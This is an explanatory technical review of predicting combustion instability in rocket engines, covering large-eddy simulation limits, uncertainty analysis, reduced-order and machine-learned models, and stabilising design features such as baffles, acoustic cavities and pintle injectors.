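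Even without drops, the simulation has to get the mixing right. Faster computers can help by resolving smaller eddies. But the simulation also needs the right density and diffusion rate for a mixture of cold oxygen, fuel and hot steam, and the formulas for these need checking against measurements at engine pressures. Guo and colleagues note that there is no established benchmark for burning flows above the critical pressure. This makes it hard to tell whether two codes disagree because of their physics or their numerical methods.

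Chemistry models may likewise match a flame's average properties without capturing its timing. Sharma and colleagues compared five sets of reactions for methane and found that even a compact set reproduced the shape of a test flame. But shape is an average property, and stability depends on how quickly the flame responds to a wave. A simulation may get that timing wrong when the flame briefly goes out and relights, even if the average shape is right.

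When Guo and colleagues sped up the neural networks in their code, the calculated temperatures changed by about 0.3 percent on average and 1.5 percent at most. The original version also used neural networks, so this shows that the faster version copies it well, but not that the reaction rates in either version are correct. Kerosene is also difficult to simulate because it is a blend of many hydrocarbons whose proportions vary. A larger computer can track more of them, but somebody still has to measure the composition and the important reaction rates. Quantum-chemical calculations could supply some of those rates, but engineers would want to test them at engine pressures.

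Urbano and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both assumed that no heat passes through the chamber wall. BKD has about 12 times as much side wall per unit of volume as the F-1, so this assumption should cause larger errors in the small chambers that researchers use to test their codes. If a team adjusts its combustion model to match results from a small chamber, the adjustment may compensate for the missing heat loss and could then be wrong for a large engine.

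| Missing physics | What more computing can do | What still needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid break-up | follow the larger drops directly near an injector | drop sizes in a firing chamber |
| Mixing above the critical pressure | resolve smaller eddies and steeper density changes | properties of mixtures at engine pressures |
| Methane and kerosene chemistry | track more substances and reactions | reaction rates and fuel composition |
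| Heat loss to walls | resolve the thin layer of gas at the wall and the heat flow into the coolant | wall heat flux and surface condition |

Simulations also need measurements of the conditions at the edges of the simulated region. According to *Emerging Trends in Numerical Simulations of Combustion Systems* (2018), modellers of gas turbines usually know only the average properties of the flow arriving from neighbouring components. Rocket engineers face the same problem when a pump or valve sends fluctuations into the injector. Sharma and colleagues describe a simulation in which a DLR chamber oscillated with cold hydrogen, although the real chamber was stable. One explanation was that conditions changed during the test, while the simulation used fixed inputs.

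Standard mesh checks don't catch these errors. Sharma and colleagues' mesh resolved more than 80 percent of the turbulent energy, a common target for large-eddy simulation. That supports their calculation of the turbulent flow, but a simulation with the wrong chemistry or wall temperature could pass the same check.

### Why chaos need not prevent prediction

Turbulence is chaotic, so tiny differences between two similar flows grow until the flows no longer match in detail. If a difference of one part in a million billion grew tenfold every 0.1 milliseconds, it would be as large as the flow's own fluctuations after 1.5 milliseconds. No measurement of the starting conditions could be precise enough to predict every eddy over a 100-millisecond run.

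Engineers need to know how much energy the flame feeds into a wave on average, and whether the wave grows. Both can be the same in two runs whose eddies are completely different, so engineers don't need to predict every eddy. At BKD's smooth operating point, Urbano and colleagues started waves of three different strengths, and after about 3 milliseconds the pressure records looked alike.

Rocket ignition provides better evidence that statistical prediction can work. At Purdue, experimenters repeated the same nominal laser-ignition test and mapped how reliably the combustor lit. *Generative prediction of laser-induced rocket ignition with dynamic latent space representations* (2026) describes large-eddy simulations of laser ignition in a model rocket combustor, each ending in success or failure. The predicted probabilities of ignition agreed with the measured ones as the laser's focus moved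 across the chamber, on average and within the 95 percent confidence intervals. The simulations could therefore predict how often ignition would succeed, but not the outcome of a particular firing.

That result concerns ignition, which is brief, and too few runs were feasible for the probabilities to converge fully. If the true probability of an event is 10 percent, 100 runs give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Those 100 runs would take about 12,800 graphics-processor hours for the small laser-ignited combustor on the 15-million-cell mesh, and about 6 billion for a full engine on a fine mesh.

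*Stability, sensitivity and optimisation of chaotic acoustic oscillations* (2019) shows that researchers can also calculate how a design change affects the average energy of a chaotic oscillation, even though the oscillation never repeats exactly.

Chaos does make prediction harder for an engine with a triggering threshold. The engine may run smoothly until an unusually large burst of turbulence pushes the pressure over the threshold. If that happens once every ten seconds on average, there is only a 1 percent chance that it will happen during a 100-millisecond simulation. A team could impose the disturbance, as Urbano and colleagues did, but would then have to work out separately how often such disturbances occur.

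Rounding errors can also grow large enough to alter the averages. Wilfong and colleagues repeated a simulation of seven exhaust plumes with numbers stored in 16, 32 and 64 bits. The 32-bit and 64-bit results looked identical, but the 16-bit run produced modestly larger plumes and more heat flowing back toward the rocket. They suspected that accumulated rounding errors had set off instabilities in the flow. This is a reason for caution with the low-precision arithmetic that makes modern chips fast.

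### Near the stability boundary

Averaging doesn't correct errors in the inputs. Suppose an engine's flame amplifies a wave at a rate of 100 per second and its losses damp it at 110 per second. The wave decays at 10 per second, so the engine is stable. If an engineer knows each number only to within 10 percent (one standard deviation), there is a 25 percent chance that the engine is actually unstable. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require knowing both numbers to within about 3 percent.

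If the losses are instead 150 per second, the same 10 percent errors leave only about a 0.3 percent chance of instability. A modestly accurate simulation could therefore be enough to show that an engine with a large margin is stable, while a much more accurate one might not settle a close case. Errors in existing methods can be much larger than 10 percent, as Purdue's correction factor of 1.8 for a simulated flame response shows.

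Sharma and colleagues' methane chamber, for example, changed from stable to unstable as the propellant temperature fell from 219 to 217 kelvin. Suppose the true boundary is at 218 kelvin and the methane temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 kelvin. An engine designed to run at 221 kelvin would be below the boundary about 16 percent of the time. At 233 kelvin, the chamber's normal temperature, the engine would almost never be below it. But if the simulated boundary is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 kelvin, the risk at 233 kelvin rises to about 7 percent. Most of that risk comes from the simulation's uncertainty, so better temperature control would barely reduce it.

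The stability boundary also depends on the hardware. Sharma and colleagues describe Japanese tests in which a single-injector hydrogen chamber became unstable when the hydrogen was colder than 60 kelvin. Narrowing the oxygen tube lowered that threshold. In American tests of an 89-kilonewton engine, the temperature at which instability began varied almost linearly with the ratio of the hydrogen and oxygen speeds. An error in a passage's width changes that ratio even if the propellants arrive at the right temperature.

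Besides lip thickness, Urbano and colleagues list recess, the distance by which the inner tube stops short of the chamber, among the small details that affect stability. The width of the hydrogen gap matters too. Making every gap in BKD 0.02 millimetres narrower would raise the hydrogen speed by about 9 percent for the same flow, and the pressure drop across the gap by about 18 percent. In an engine with 528 injectors, independent errors of this size would mostly average out. But a worn tool that narrowed every gap would change the hydrogen speed and pressure drop throughout the engine, and a simulation based on the drawings would not include the change.

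Some systems are even more sensitive. *Real-time thermoacoustic data assimilation* (2021) points out that growth rates can change arbitrarily fast with a small change in the flame's delay near an exceptional point, a combination of settings at which two modes merge, with the same frequency, growth rate and shape. Close to the simplest kind of exceptional point, an error of ε in the delay or another input shifts the growth rate by an amount proportional to √ε, so reducing the input error 100-fold reduces the error in the growth rate only tenfold.

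### What uncertainty studies can tell an engineer

An engineer can calculate the probability that a mode will grow, rather than simply classify it as stable or unstable. The usual method is to calculate the growth rate for many plausible sets of inputs and count how many of the rates are positive. *Stability analysis of thermo-acoustic nonlinear eigenproblems in annular combustors. Part II* (2016) describes this for ring-shaped gas-turbine combustors. To reduce the amount of computation, researchers calculate how steeply the growth rate changes with each input, then concentrate on the few that affect it most.

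Running a simulation hundreds of times works well with acoustic models, which take little computing time. Large-eddy simulations of a full engine take too long to repeat that often, so researchers use a limited number of runs to build faster substitutes, which have errors of their own.

A probability calculated this way covers only the uncertainties that the engineer included. *Emerging Trends in Numerical Simulations of Combustion Systems* distinguishes uncertain numbers in a model, such as reaction rates, from errors in the model's form. Varying a reaction rate by 20 percent in a thousand runs shows how much the rate matters, but it can't reveal that the model leaves out drops or heat loss, because every run shares the omission. Schmitt and colleagues' simulations of BKD got the effect of hydrogen temperature backwards, and repeating them with slightly different inputs might have given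 the same wrong result.

Firings are useful because the real engine includes whatever the model left out. From a few growth rates measured on the hardware, engineers can tell whether a simulation is wrong by 5 percent or by a factor of two, which no number of simulations can establish alone.

### What the Navier–Stokes proofs change

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a viscous fluid, and large-eddy simulation solves an averaged form of them. In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to prove that the full equations can predict infinite speeds. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported further proofs by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, who also relied heavily on AI. They showed that this can happen without any outside force, both in the Navier–Stokes equations and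 in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

These are major results in mathematics, but they concern incompressible fluids, whose density doesn't change under pressure. Such fluids can't carry sound waves, so the equations in the proofs leave out the oscillation. They also leave out the flame that drives it.

The breakdown also requires a very special flow. In a post about an earlier proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, Tao (2026) explained that their approach adds small, rapidly varying disturbances one after another. The larger motions amplify each disturbance so that it takes over at the right moment for the next. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, calls the scenario in OpenAI's proof so contrived that it is unlikely to matter in a real physical system. Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence engineering company, told Kovac that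 the effect on engineering was "not much".

Engine simulations take a lot of computing time because they need billions of cells and millions of steps, and a proof that some flows break down doesn't reduce either number. The proofs also don't address the main sources of error, which are coarse meshes, approximate combustion models and uncertain inputs. Mathematicians may eventually turn the methods behind the proofs into better algorithms, and Beroz considers improved simulation one possible benefit. For now, an engineer would use the same mesh, time step and combustion model as before.

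## Reduced-order and machine-learned models

A detailed simulation of a chamber produces far more numbers than an engineer needs to decide whether a pressure wave will grow. Researchers have therefore tried to replace much of the calculation with faster models fitted to data from simulations or sensors. Such a model can do three jobs: speed up a simulation that engineers already trust, warn of instability in a running engine, or predict whether an unbuilt design will be stable. Only the third could make full-scale firing unnecessary, and a model that does one of the other jobs well may be no use for it.

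### From snapshots to a small model

A reduced-order model is a fast approximation of an expensive simulation, built from a limited set of its results. To build the projection-based kind, researchers run the detailed simulation briefly and save snapshots of the pressure, temperature, velocity and composition in every cell. They then look for a few spatial patterns that, added together in varying amounts, reproduce the snapshots as closely as possible. The usual method, proper orthogonal decomposition, picks the patterns that account for most of the variation. With seven patterns, the state q of the gas at position x and time t becomes

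q(x, t) ≈ q̄(x) + a₁(t)φ₁(x) + a₂(t)φ₂(x) + … + a₇(t)φ₇(x)

where q̄ is the average state, each φ is a pattern and each a is an amount that changes in time. Seven numbers then replace values in tens of thousands of cells.

Reduced-order models that combine a few fixed spatial patterns are well suited to sound waves. A wave that sloshes across a fixed diameter needs one pattern. A wave that spins around the wall needs two, because cos(ωt − θ) = cos ωt cos θ + sin ωt sin θ, where θ is the angle around the chamber. Flames are harder to model this way because a few fixed patterns can't reproduce a thin flame front in every position it passes through.

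The model also has to calculate how the amounts change, and Gatza and Huang use the flow equations themselves for this. In simplified form, the error left over in each time step, called the residual, is

r = (3/2)qⁿ − 2qⁿ⁻¹ + ½qⁿ⁻² − Δt f(qⁿ)

Here n counts the time steps, Δt is the length of a step, and f is the rate of change that the flow equations give. A full simulation adjusts every cell until r is practically zero. The reduced model can adjust only its seven amounts, so it uses the values that minimize the sum of the squares of r. To save more time, it calculates r in only 1 percent of the cells and estimates the rest from the patterns.

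Gatza and Huang deal with moving flames by updating the patterns during the run. At each step, the program re-estimates the gas state from the flow equations, then adjusts the patterns so that the same seven amounts reproduce it. On most steps it does this only in the sampled cells, but every fifth step it updates the patterns everywhere and picks new cells to sample.

### A combustor assembled from parts

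For a full engine, this method seems to require the simulation it is meant to avoid. Gatza and Huang get around most of that problem by modelling the parts separately. Their test combustor has seven injectors in a row. They built one model for an injector beside a wall, one for an interior injector, and one for the chamber and nozzle downstream.

To train the injector models, the team simulated an interior injector with a neighbour on each side, and a wall injector with one neighbour. Buffer regions around each group imitated the surrounding flow, and open boundaries let sound escape so that the small domain would not add resonances of its own. Training the downstream model required simulating the whole chamber, but the fast injector models replaced the detailed calculation inside the seven injectors. The team then joined the seven injector models and the downstream model by matching the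 flow of mass, momentum and energy across each boundary.

Each simulation supplied ten training snapshots spread over 0.1 milliseconds, little more than half the 0.18-millisecond cycle of one of the combustor's acoustic modes, at 5,500 hertz. The joined model then ran for 20 milliseconds, 200 times as long as the snapshots covered, which would hardly have been possible with fixed patterns.

The team compared it with the detailed simulation in four cases. The training data came only from the baseline conditions.

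| Case | Result of the detailed simulation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | strong sideways oscillation | 7.6 |
| No fuel to the centre injector | lower frequencies, larger amplitudes, a new mode near 5,500 Hz | 7.7 |
| No fuel to the centre injector and one wall injector | lower frequencies again, cooler gas on one side | 7.7 |
| Wall injectors recessed 50 percent more deeply | much weaker main modes | 7.7 |

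The fast model reproduced all these changes. Gatza and Huang show this with frequency spectra and with maps of average temperature and temperature fluctuations, but they give no percentage errors. They argue, reasonably, that comparing two chaotic flows moment by moment would be misleading. But that argument doesn't apply to the amplitude or growth rate of a mode, and an engineer working near a stability boundary would need to know the error in those.

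The fuel shutdowns and the deeper recess fairly tested the model on unfamiliar conditions. However, the combustor oscillated in all four cases, so the tests did not show whether the model can distinguish a stable design from an unstable one. The test case was also two-dimensional, with 370,000 cells, so it could not contain a spinning wave. The team plans to try a three-dimensional combustor with nine injectors next.

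If the same speed-up held for a full engine, a fine simulation on 10,000 graphics processors would go from eight and a half months to about five weeks, not counting training. The downstream training run also started from a snapshot of the full baseline simulation, which engineers would not have for a new engine.

A model of this kind runs faster than the detailed simulation it is built from, but at best it is equally accurate. Even a perfect reduced-order model of the BKD simulations that got the effect of hydrogen temperature backwards would make the same mistake.

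### Classifying a simulated pressure record

A learned classifier can use the pressure at a single point instead of the whole flow field. *Data-driven stability analysis in a multi-element supercritical Liquid Oxygen-methane combustor* (Bhattacharya, Sharma and De, 2025) tests this approach on the simulations of the seven-injector methane chamber that became unstable when the methane was cooled to 217 kelvin. The simulations provided 60 milliseconds of pressure data, or 6,000 points, for each of seven methane temperatures.

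They used reservoir computing, in which the pressure signal drives a network of randomly connected nodes. Their network had 200 nodes, and its state x changed at each step n according to

x(n) = 0.7x(n − 1) + 0.3 tanh[W₁u(n) + W₂x(n − 1)]

where u is the pressure and W₁ and W₂ are tables of random numbers that never change. (The full version also has a constant input.) Because each state depends on the one before, the network holds a fading memory of recent pressures. Training consists only of finding the weighted sum of the node values that best predicts the pressure, which is a form of linear regression and takes a fraction of a second.

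Bhattacharya and colleagues trained the network on the first 48 milliseconds of each record and had it predict the last 12. A regular oscillation is easier to predict than combustion noise, so a small prediction error suggests instability. They classified a case as unstable if its root-mean-square error was at most 0.9, with similar limits on two other error measures. These limits are loose, because the team had scaled each record to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

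The method classified six of the seven cases correctly. It labelled the seventh, at 219 kelvin, unstable, although the full instability did not begin until 217 kelvin. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as a useful safety margin, and the pressure at 219 kelvin showed larger and partly regular fluctuations. But the errors at the two temperatures were almost identical, so no choice of limit could have separated them reliably. The team also set the limits using the same seven cases, so a fair test would need new ones.

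The classification took less than half a second per case, while each simulation took about 240 hours on a 560-core machine. But the classifier needs the simulation's output, so it reduces computing time little, if at all. It cannot classify a methane temperature that has not been simulated, and once a simulation is complete, an engineer can usually see a large oscillation in the output.

The classifier could save a lot of time if it recognized an approaching instability early in a run. At 200 kelvin, the oscillation took about 31 milliseconds to appear, so a warning based on the first 10 milliseconds would have been valuable. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test this. They started recording only after more than 300 cycles of the lowest lengthwise mode, to let the simulation's startup effects fade.

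Two other methods did worse on the same records. Permutation entropy, a measure of disorder, dropped sharply only after the instability had begun. A recurrence network, which links moments when the pressure behaves similarly, indicated that the signal became less regular as instability approached, although it became more regular.

### Warnings from a running chamber

Early warning is easier in one respect, because the engine already exists and its sensors respond to the real flame. In *Early Detection of Thermoacoustic Instabilities in a Cryogenic Rocket Thrust Chamber*, Waxenegger-Wilfing, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) used pressure records from ten firings of BKD. They measured how often the pressure returned to earlier patterns during the previous 200 milliseconds and whether that was changing. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of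 data, to recognize the last 200 milliseconds before an instability.

The team trained it on six firings and tested it on the other four, which contained eight instabilities. It gave satisfactory warning of six. For one of the other two, the warning turned on and off, then stopped before the oscillation began. For the other, it came too late. With only eight cases, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 97 percent.

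The classifier's more impressive successes included a firing with shorter oxygen injectors than any in the training data. It also predicted two of three instabilities of a rarer, more violent type, in which pressure swings could exceed 75 percent of chamber pressure. Those oscillations can appear and disappear while operating conditions stay constant, and nobody had identified what triggers them.

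False alarms are a serious problem for a flight engine. The rates below apply to individual moments in the record, and the last column is calculated for a computer that checks for danger every 200 milliseconds during a 150-second burn.

| False-positive rate | Pre-instability moments detected | False positives per burn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49% | about 4 |
| 1% | 61% | about 8 |
| 2% | 80% | 15 |

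There would be fewer separate alarms than false positives, because false positives tend to come in clusters. Some false positives were also correct warnings that came too early. The signal crossed the threshold 400 milliseconds before one instability, and the scoring counted the first half of that warning as false. Even so, a computer that shut down a flight engine at every alarm would probably end many healthy flights.

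On a test stand, a false alarm of instability only interrupts one firing. *Early detection of combustion instabilities in liquid rocket engines* (Martin, Börner and colleagues, 2024) argues that stopping a test before damage starts would save development time and money. It would also let engineers explore dangerous operating conditions while losing less hardware.

A model can give a longer warning if its inputs also include what the operators plan to do. *Forecasting Thermoacoustic Instabilities in Liquid Propellant Rocket Engines* (Sengupta, Waxenegger-Wilfing and colleagues, 2021) forecast the strength of BKD's pressure fluctuations 500 milliseconds ahead, using inputs that included sensor readings and the planned propellant flows. Near the start of an instability, the errors were 25 to 40 percent smaller than those from assuming that the fluctuations would stay the same.

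Chamber pressure, mixture ratio and planned flows alone gave about two-thirds of the best model's improvement. Every test firing followed the same sequence of operating points, and BKD reliably became unstable at one of them, so the model had partly learned the test schedule. The remaining improvement came from pressure, temperature and other sensor data, which would matter more for a triggered instability, because that cannot be predicted from the operating point alone.

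Sengupta and colleagues made each forecast with 25 neural networks that started from different random settings. The networks' forecasts tend to differ more in unfamiliar conditions, so their spread indicates how far to trust the result. When the team replaced the signal from an optical probe with noise, the spread grew sharply. An engine controller could use the spread to decide when to ignore a forecast based on a broken sensor.

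Forecasts during ignition have been less successful. In a project for the European Space Agency, Waxenegger-Wilfing, Dresia and colleagues tried to predict pressure fluctuations 150 milliseconds ahead in another DLR chamber (*Machine Learning Methods for Design and Operation of Chemical Space Propulsion Engines*, 2025). The networks' predictions followed the general trend but were off by 0.4 to 0.5 bar in the worst test ignitions, and the team judged them too inaccurate for reliable use. They attributed the errors to the small amount of training data and the complicated behaviour of a starting engine.

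Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to a small rocket combustor with an adjustable length, training deep-learning models on 12 groups of firings. *Data-driven identification of the critical transition to thermoacoustic instability* reports warning signs in a full-scale solid rocket motor, including a change in how the pressure signal's energy is spread over frequencies. Full-scale examples are rare, and a warning during the burn is of little use because operators cannot throttle a solid motor.

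Sensors cannot warn of a disturbance that has not yet reached the chamber. If a gas bubble in a fuel line sets off a wave that grows to full strength in 90 milliseconds, a system designed to detect gradual changes over 200 milliseconds will probably detect it too late.

### Neural networks in place of the flow solver

A neural surrogate is a neural network that learns to advance the whole flow from one moment to the next without solving the flow equations. *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* (2026) reviews work on these networks and on narrower ones that speed up only part of a simulation, such as the chemistry. The narrower use is more mature, and Guo and colleagues' exascale code already depends on it. Replacing the whole solver would save much more time, but small errors can build up from step to step.

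*Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a dozen types of surrogate on 11 sets of detailed simulations. One set modeled a methane-oxygen rocket combustor with seven injectors in three dimensions, using a mesh of about 13.5 million cells. It contained only six runs, at two mixture ratios and three thrust levels, to be divided among training, tuning and testing.

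Most of the surrogates tried on this combustor reached a relative error of almost 100 percent within a few steps, which means the error was about as large as the quantity they were predicting. The best one, DeepONet, still produced a plume that was too hot and too smooth. On a two-dimensional flame from a single injector, DeepONet captured how far the jet penetrated but blurred the layers where the propellants mixed and burned. That is a serious fault in a stability calculation, because much of the heat release takes place in those layers.

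A surrogate model can be accurate on average and still get the dynamics wrong. For a simulated detonation, several surrogates had a correlation above 0.8 with the correct result but mispredicted how the detonation's cells changed in size. A surrogate for a rocket chamber could likewise match most of the temperature field but predict heat release at the wrong point in the pressure cycle.

### Would more data be enough to judge an unbuilt engine?

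Six runs are very few, and more would almost certainly improve the surrogates. But even a large collection of firings may not enable a network to judge new designs, because most of the existing data come from the same few designs.

Sengupta and colleagues' five firings lasted 330 seconds in total, which gives 6,600 examples of 50 milliseconds each. These examples all come from one chamber, BKD, and include only ten instabilities. A network trained on them can learn to predict when BKD will become unstable, but not how a different injector would have behaved.

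The F-1 programme's records are the closest thing to a large full-scale data set, but they have the same weakness, because about two-thirds of the firings in Rocketdyne's table used one combination of injector and baffle. A network trained on them would be informative mainly about one family of kerosene injectors and would be almost no help in predicting the stability of a methane engine.

Engineers cannot easily pool records from many programmes either. Companies treat detailed firing data as trade secrets, and US export rules restrict who may see technical data on rocket engines. Programmes also put sensors in different places and record at different rates.

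Failures are even scarcer, because engineers try to avoid them. None of the 46 firings of the J-2X development engines had a serious instability, so they give a classifier no examples of what it is supposed to detect. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) shows that such examples can improve predictions. Its early-warning model used a handful of earlier records as a guide, including records from a laboratory combustor. The model performed better when all of these records came from runs that ended in instability, and in that case it outperformed a specialized alternative.

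Simulations could supply data on thousands of designs, including as many failures as needed, but a network trained on that data would also learn any error the simulations share.

A partial remedy is transfer learning, in which researchers train a network on plentiful simulated data and then adjust it with a few measurements. In the European project, a network that predicted wall temperatures in cooling channels had an average error of 445 kelvin in its worst test. Adjusting it with a small set of measurements reduced the worst average error to about 60 kelvin. But Waxenegger-Wilfing and colleagues found that the adjusted network had specialized in the new hardware instead of becoming more general. Such a network is useful for a chamber that engineers have already fired, but an unbuilt engine has no measurements with which to adjust it.

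### Building in the physics

Another response to the shortage of data is to build known physics into the model, so that it doesn't have to learn conservation of mass or the behaviour of sound from examples. One way is to penalize a network during training whenever its output violates the governing equations. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) describes a network of this type that learned the oscillations of a laboratory burner from an acoustic model combined with a van der Pol oscillator, a simple equation for self-sustaining vibrations. The final test of the network used experimental data.

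Gatza and Huang's model is stronger evidence that physics can replace data, since it needed only ten snapshots for each type of component and still reproduced changes that were absent from them. They argue that purely learned models often violate physical laws, work only over a narrow range of conditions and need far more training data. Gatza and Huang's combustor was two-dimensional, so their result isn't directly comparable with the failures that Mao and colleagues found. Their model also used the flow equations throughout the run, which limited the speed-up to less than eightfold. According to Mao and colleagues, other models that retain a conventional solver also work better under new conditions but save less time.

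The benefit also depends on which physics the model includes. The van der Pol equation doesn't calculate how propellants mix and burn, which is the uncertain part. Gatza and Huang's equations include both processes, but use the same approximate models that limit large-eddy simulation.

The most promising use of machine learning may therefore be to predict a flame's response from the shape of its injector, rather than to predict the behaviour of a whole engine. Researchers could train a network on many small experiments and single-injector simulations, and use established equations for the acoustics. Small rigs are cheap enough to fire unstable designs deliberately, which would provide the missing data on failures. The network would still need data from larger chambers to learn how neighbouring flames interact.

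Engineers would also need a way to check such a model before trusting it on an unfired engine. Mao and colleagues point out that their field has no equivalent of CASP, the long-running contest in which researchers predict protein structures without knowing the answers. A similar contest for rocket engines would need a lot of hardware. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model passes fewer than 5 percent of unstable designs, engineers would have to test it on about 60 unstable designs not used to develop it, and it would have to reject all of them. That is nearly twice the 32 combinations, stable and unstable, that Rocketdyne fired for the F-1.

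## Engines designed to avoid instability

No one has 60 unstable engines available for testing a predictive model. But a rough prediction is good enough if the energy the wave loses exceeds the energy the flame adds by a wide margin. Designers can get that margin by modifying an ordinary chamber or by choosing a type of engine with a good stability record.

### Baffles

Baffles divide the space next to the injector face into compartments. The F-1's 13 compartments averaged about 25 centimetres across. At a sound speed of 920 metres per second, the lowest sideways resonance of a compartment that size is about 1,900 hertz. Gas between the baffles therefore could not slosh freely at 500 hertz, and the wave moved the flames there much less.

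Baffle blades shield only the region they enclose, which in the F-1 was 7.6 centimetres deep. They hardly affect lengthwise modes, in which gas moves parallel to them. Radial modes move gas along spoke-like blades, so only ring-shaped blades obstruct them. Baffles also reduce efficiency, as they did on the F-1, because some of the propellant has to cool them.

### Acoustic cavities

The simplest acoustic cavity is a tube that opens into the chamber and is closed at the far end. Gas rushes in and out of its mouth as the chamber pressure rises and falls. This motion is strongest when the tube is a quarter of a wavelength long:

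L = c/(4f)

where L is the tube's length, c is the speed of sound inside it and f is the frequency of the mode. The moving gas rubs against the walls and sheds eddies at the mouth, which turns some of the wave's energy into heat.

To damp a 2,000-hertz mode, the tube should be 16 centimetres long if the sound speed is 1,300 metres per second. But gas in a cavity is usually cooler than gas in the chamber. At half the absolute temperature, the correct length would be 11.5 centimetres, and a 16-centimetre tube would resonate at about 1,400 hertz and do little to damp that mode.

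Oschwald, Faragó and colleagues, in *Resonance Frequencies and Damping of a Combustor Acoustically Coupled to an Absorber*, point out that the temperature along a cavity is rarely known in advance and changes rapidly during start-up. They also found a problem that remains even when the temperature is uniform. If the chamber and the cavity contain the same gas, the formula gives a cavity length of 0.853 times the chamber's radius for the first tangential mode. They attached a tube of that length to a chamber 20 centimetres wide, filled it with air and excited it with a loudspeaker.

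The original resonance split into two, one slightly below the old frequency and one slightly above, although the tube had less than 1 percent of the chamber's volume. A third resonance stayed at exactly the old frequency. Its pressure did not vary at the point opposite the tube, and presumably not at the tube's mouth, so the tube could not damp it. A ring of cavities avoids that problem, but the cavities still change the frequencies they are meant to match. Oschwald and colleagues concluded that the simple formula does not give the best damping.

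Cavities take up less of the injector face than baffles do, but each size works only over a narrow band of frequencies. They are also awkward in large engines, since by the same rule an F-1 would have needed tubes about 43 centimetres long.

### Stiffer injectors

An injector's stiffness is the pressure drop across it divided by the chamber pressure. Flow varies with the square root of the pressure drop. If the liquid responded instantly, a 1 percent rise in chamber pressure would reduce the flow by about 6 percent at the F-1's fuel-side stiffness of 8 percent, but by only 2.5 percent at a stiffness of 20 percent. Casiano, Hulka and Yang, in *Liquid-Propellant Rocket Engine Throttling*, give 15 to 20 percent as the usual target stiffness.

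NASA tested the effect in 1964 on a modified RL10, a hydrogen-oxygen engine. At one mixture ratio, an injector with an oxygen-side stiffness of 20 percent began chugging when the engine throttled down to 32 percent of full thrust. With a stiffness of 33 percent, chugging began at 25 percent thrust, and an injector with a stiffness of 60 percent never chugged.

A stiff injector requires higher pump pressure, especially in an engine that throttles deeply. In an injector with fixed holes, the pressure drop falls with the square of the flow while the chamber pressure falls in proportion to the flow, so stiffness, the ratio of the two, falls in proportion to thrust. An engine that needs a stiffness of 5 percent at a tenth of its thrust must therefore have 50 percent at full thrust.

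Injector stiffness mainly prevents chugging. In Project Thumper, an American missile programme of the late 1940s, an injector with a high pressure drop eliminated oscillations of 10 to 20 hertz, but most of the tests with it produced a "whistling" instability at 1,100 to 1,500 hertz. The F-1 injector that passed its flight-rating test recovered from disturbances created by bombs, even though its fuel-side stiffness was well below the usual target.

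### Spreading out the burning

Designers can also make the propellants burn over a greater length of the chamber, so that less of the heat is released at the same point in the wave's cycle. Time-lag theory suggests that this helps only up to a point, because varying the delay before the propellants burn averages out the flame's response to the pressure one delay earlier, but not its response to the present pressure.

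At the worst delay for a 500-hertz wave, the two responses contribute equally, so scatter in the delay can remove at most half the driving. A scatter of 0.5 milliseconds around a 1-millisecond delay removes about 35 percent. In the earlier example, this would reduce the maximum driving rate from 100 to about 65 per second, which still exceeds the losses of 60, so the chamber would remain slightly unstable.

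Slower burning also needs a longer chamber, or some propellant leaves the nozzle unburned. Lengthening a chamber as wide as the F-1's by 25 centimetres would add about 0.8 square metres of wall to cool.

None of these changes guarantees stability, and a small change elsewhere in the design can still make the engine unstable. In the single-injector combustor described in *Measurement and analysis of an unstable model rocket combustor*, narrowing the injector face from 1.1 to 0.76 centimetres raised the pressure oscillations from 2 to 40 percent of the average chamber pressure.

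### The pintle injector

A pintle injector replaces the hundreds of holes in an ordinary injector with one large element on the chamber's axis. In the descent engine of the Apollo lunar module, fuel flowed out of a ring-shaped gap around a central post, forming a hollow sheet. Oxidizer flowed through the post, out sideways through 36 holes near its tip, and into the sheet. A sliding sleeve changed the size of the gap and the holes, which let the engine throttle down to a tenth of its full thrust.

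The American company TRW developed the pintle design. Stoddard, who worked there, reported in *Inherent stability of central element coaxial liquid-liquid injectors* (1993) that TRW had never experienced combustion instability in any pintle engine in more than thirty years. The engines produced from about 22 to 1.1 million newtons of thrust, burned 21 combinations of propellants, and had no baffles or acoustic cavities. Stoddard acknowledged that nobody had done a definitive study of why they were stable.

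One explanation is the flame's position. A first tangential mode has no pressure swing on the axis, so heat released there cannot drive it. The first radial mode did not appear in the descent engine either, although its pressure swing is largest on the axis. Casiano and colleagues suggest that the radial mode was absent because the propellants burned in a ring around the axis.

These two explanations are in tension. If heat release follows the local pressure, a ring-shaped flame at 30 percent of the chamber's radius drives the tangential mode about a fifth as strongly as a flame at the wall would, and the radial mode about half as strongly as a flame on the axis would. The radial mode's pressure swing vanishes at about 63 percent of the radius, but a flame there drives the tangential mode 70 percent as strongly as one at the wall. Flame position can therefore weaken both modes, but it probably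 cannot explain the whole record.

The descent engine provides the best evidence of stability. In more than 2,800 tests, 31 of them with bombs, engineers detected no tangential or radial modes. If the bomb tests were independent and equally demanding, the chance of a bomb starting an instability was below about 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the engine produced about 44 kilonewtons of thrust, less than 1 percent of the F-1's.

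TRW later tested a much larger hydrogen-oxygen pintle engine, with a thrust of about 2,900 kilonewtons. Spaceflight Now reported TRW's claim of "absolute combustion stability" after firings at full thrust and at 65 percent. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *TR-106* lists 12 performance tests and four stability tests, in a programme that included bombs. Four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent. These tests are the only public evidence in that record for a pintle chamber close to the size of the F-1's, and the engine never flew.

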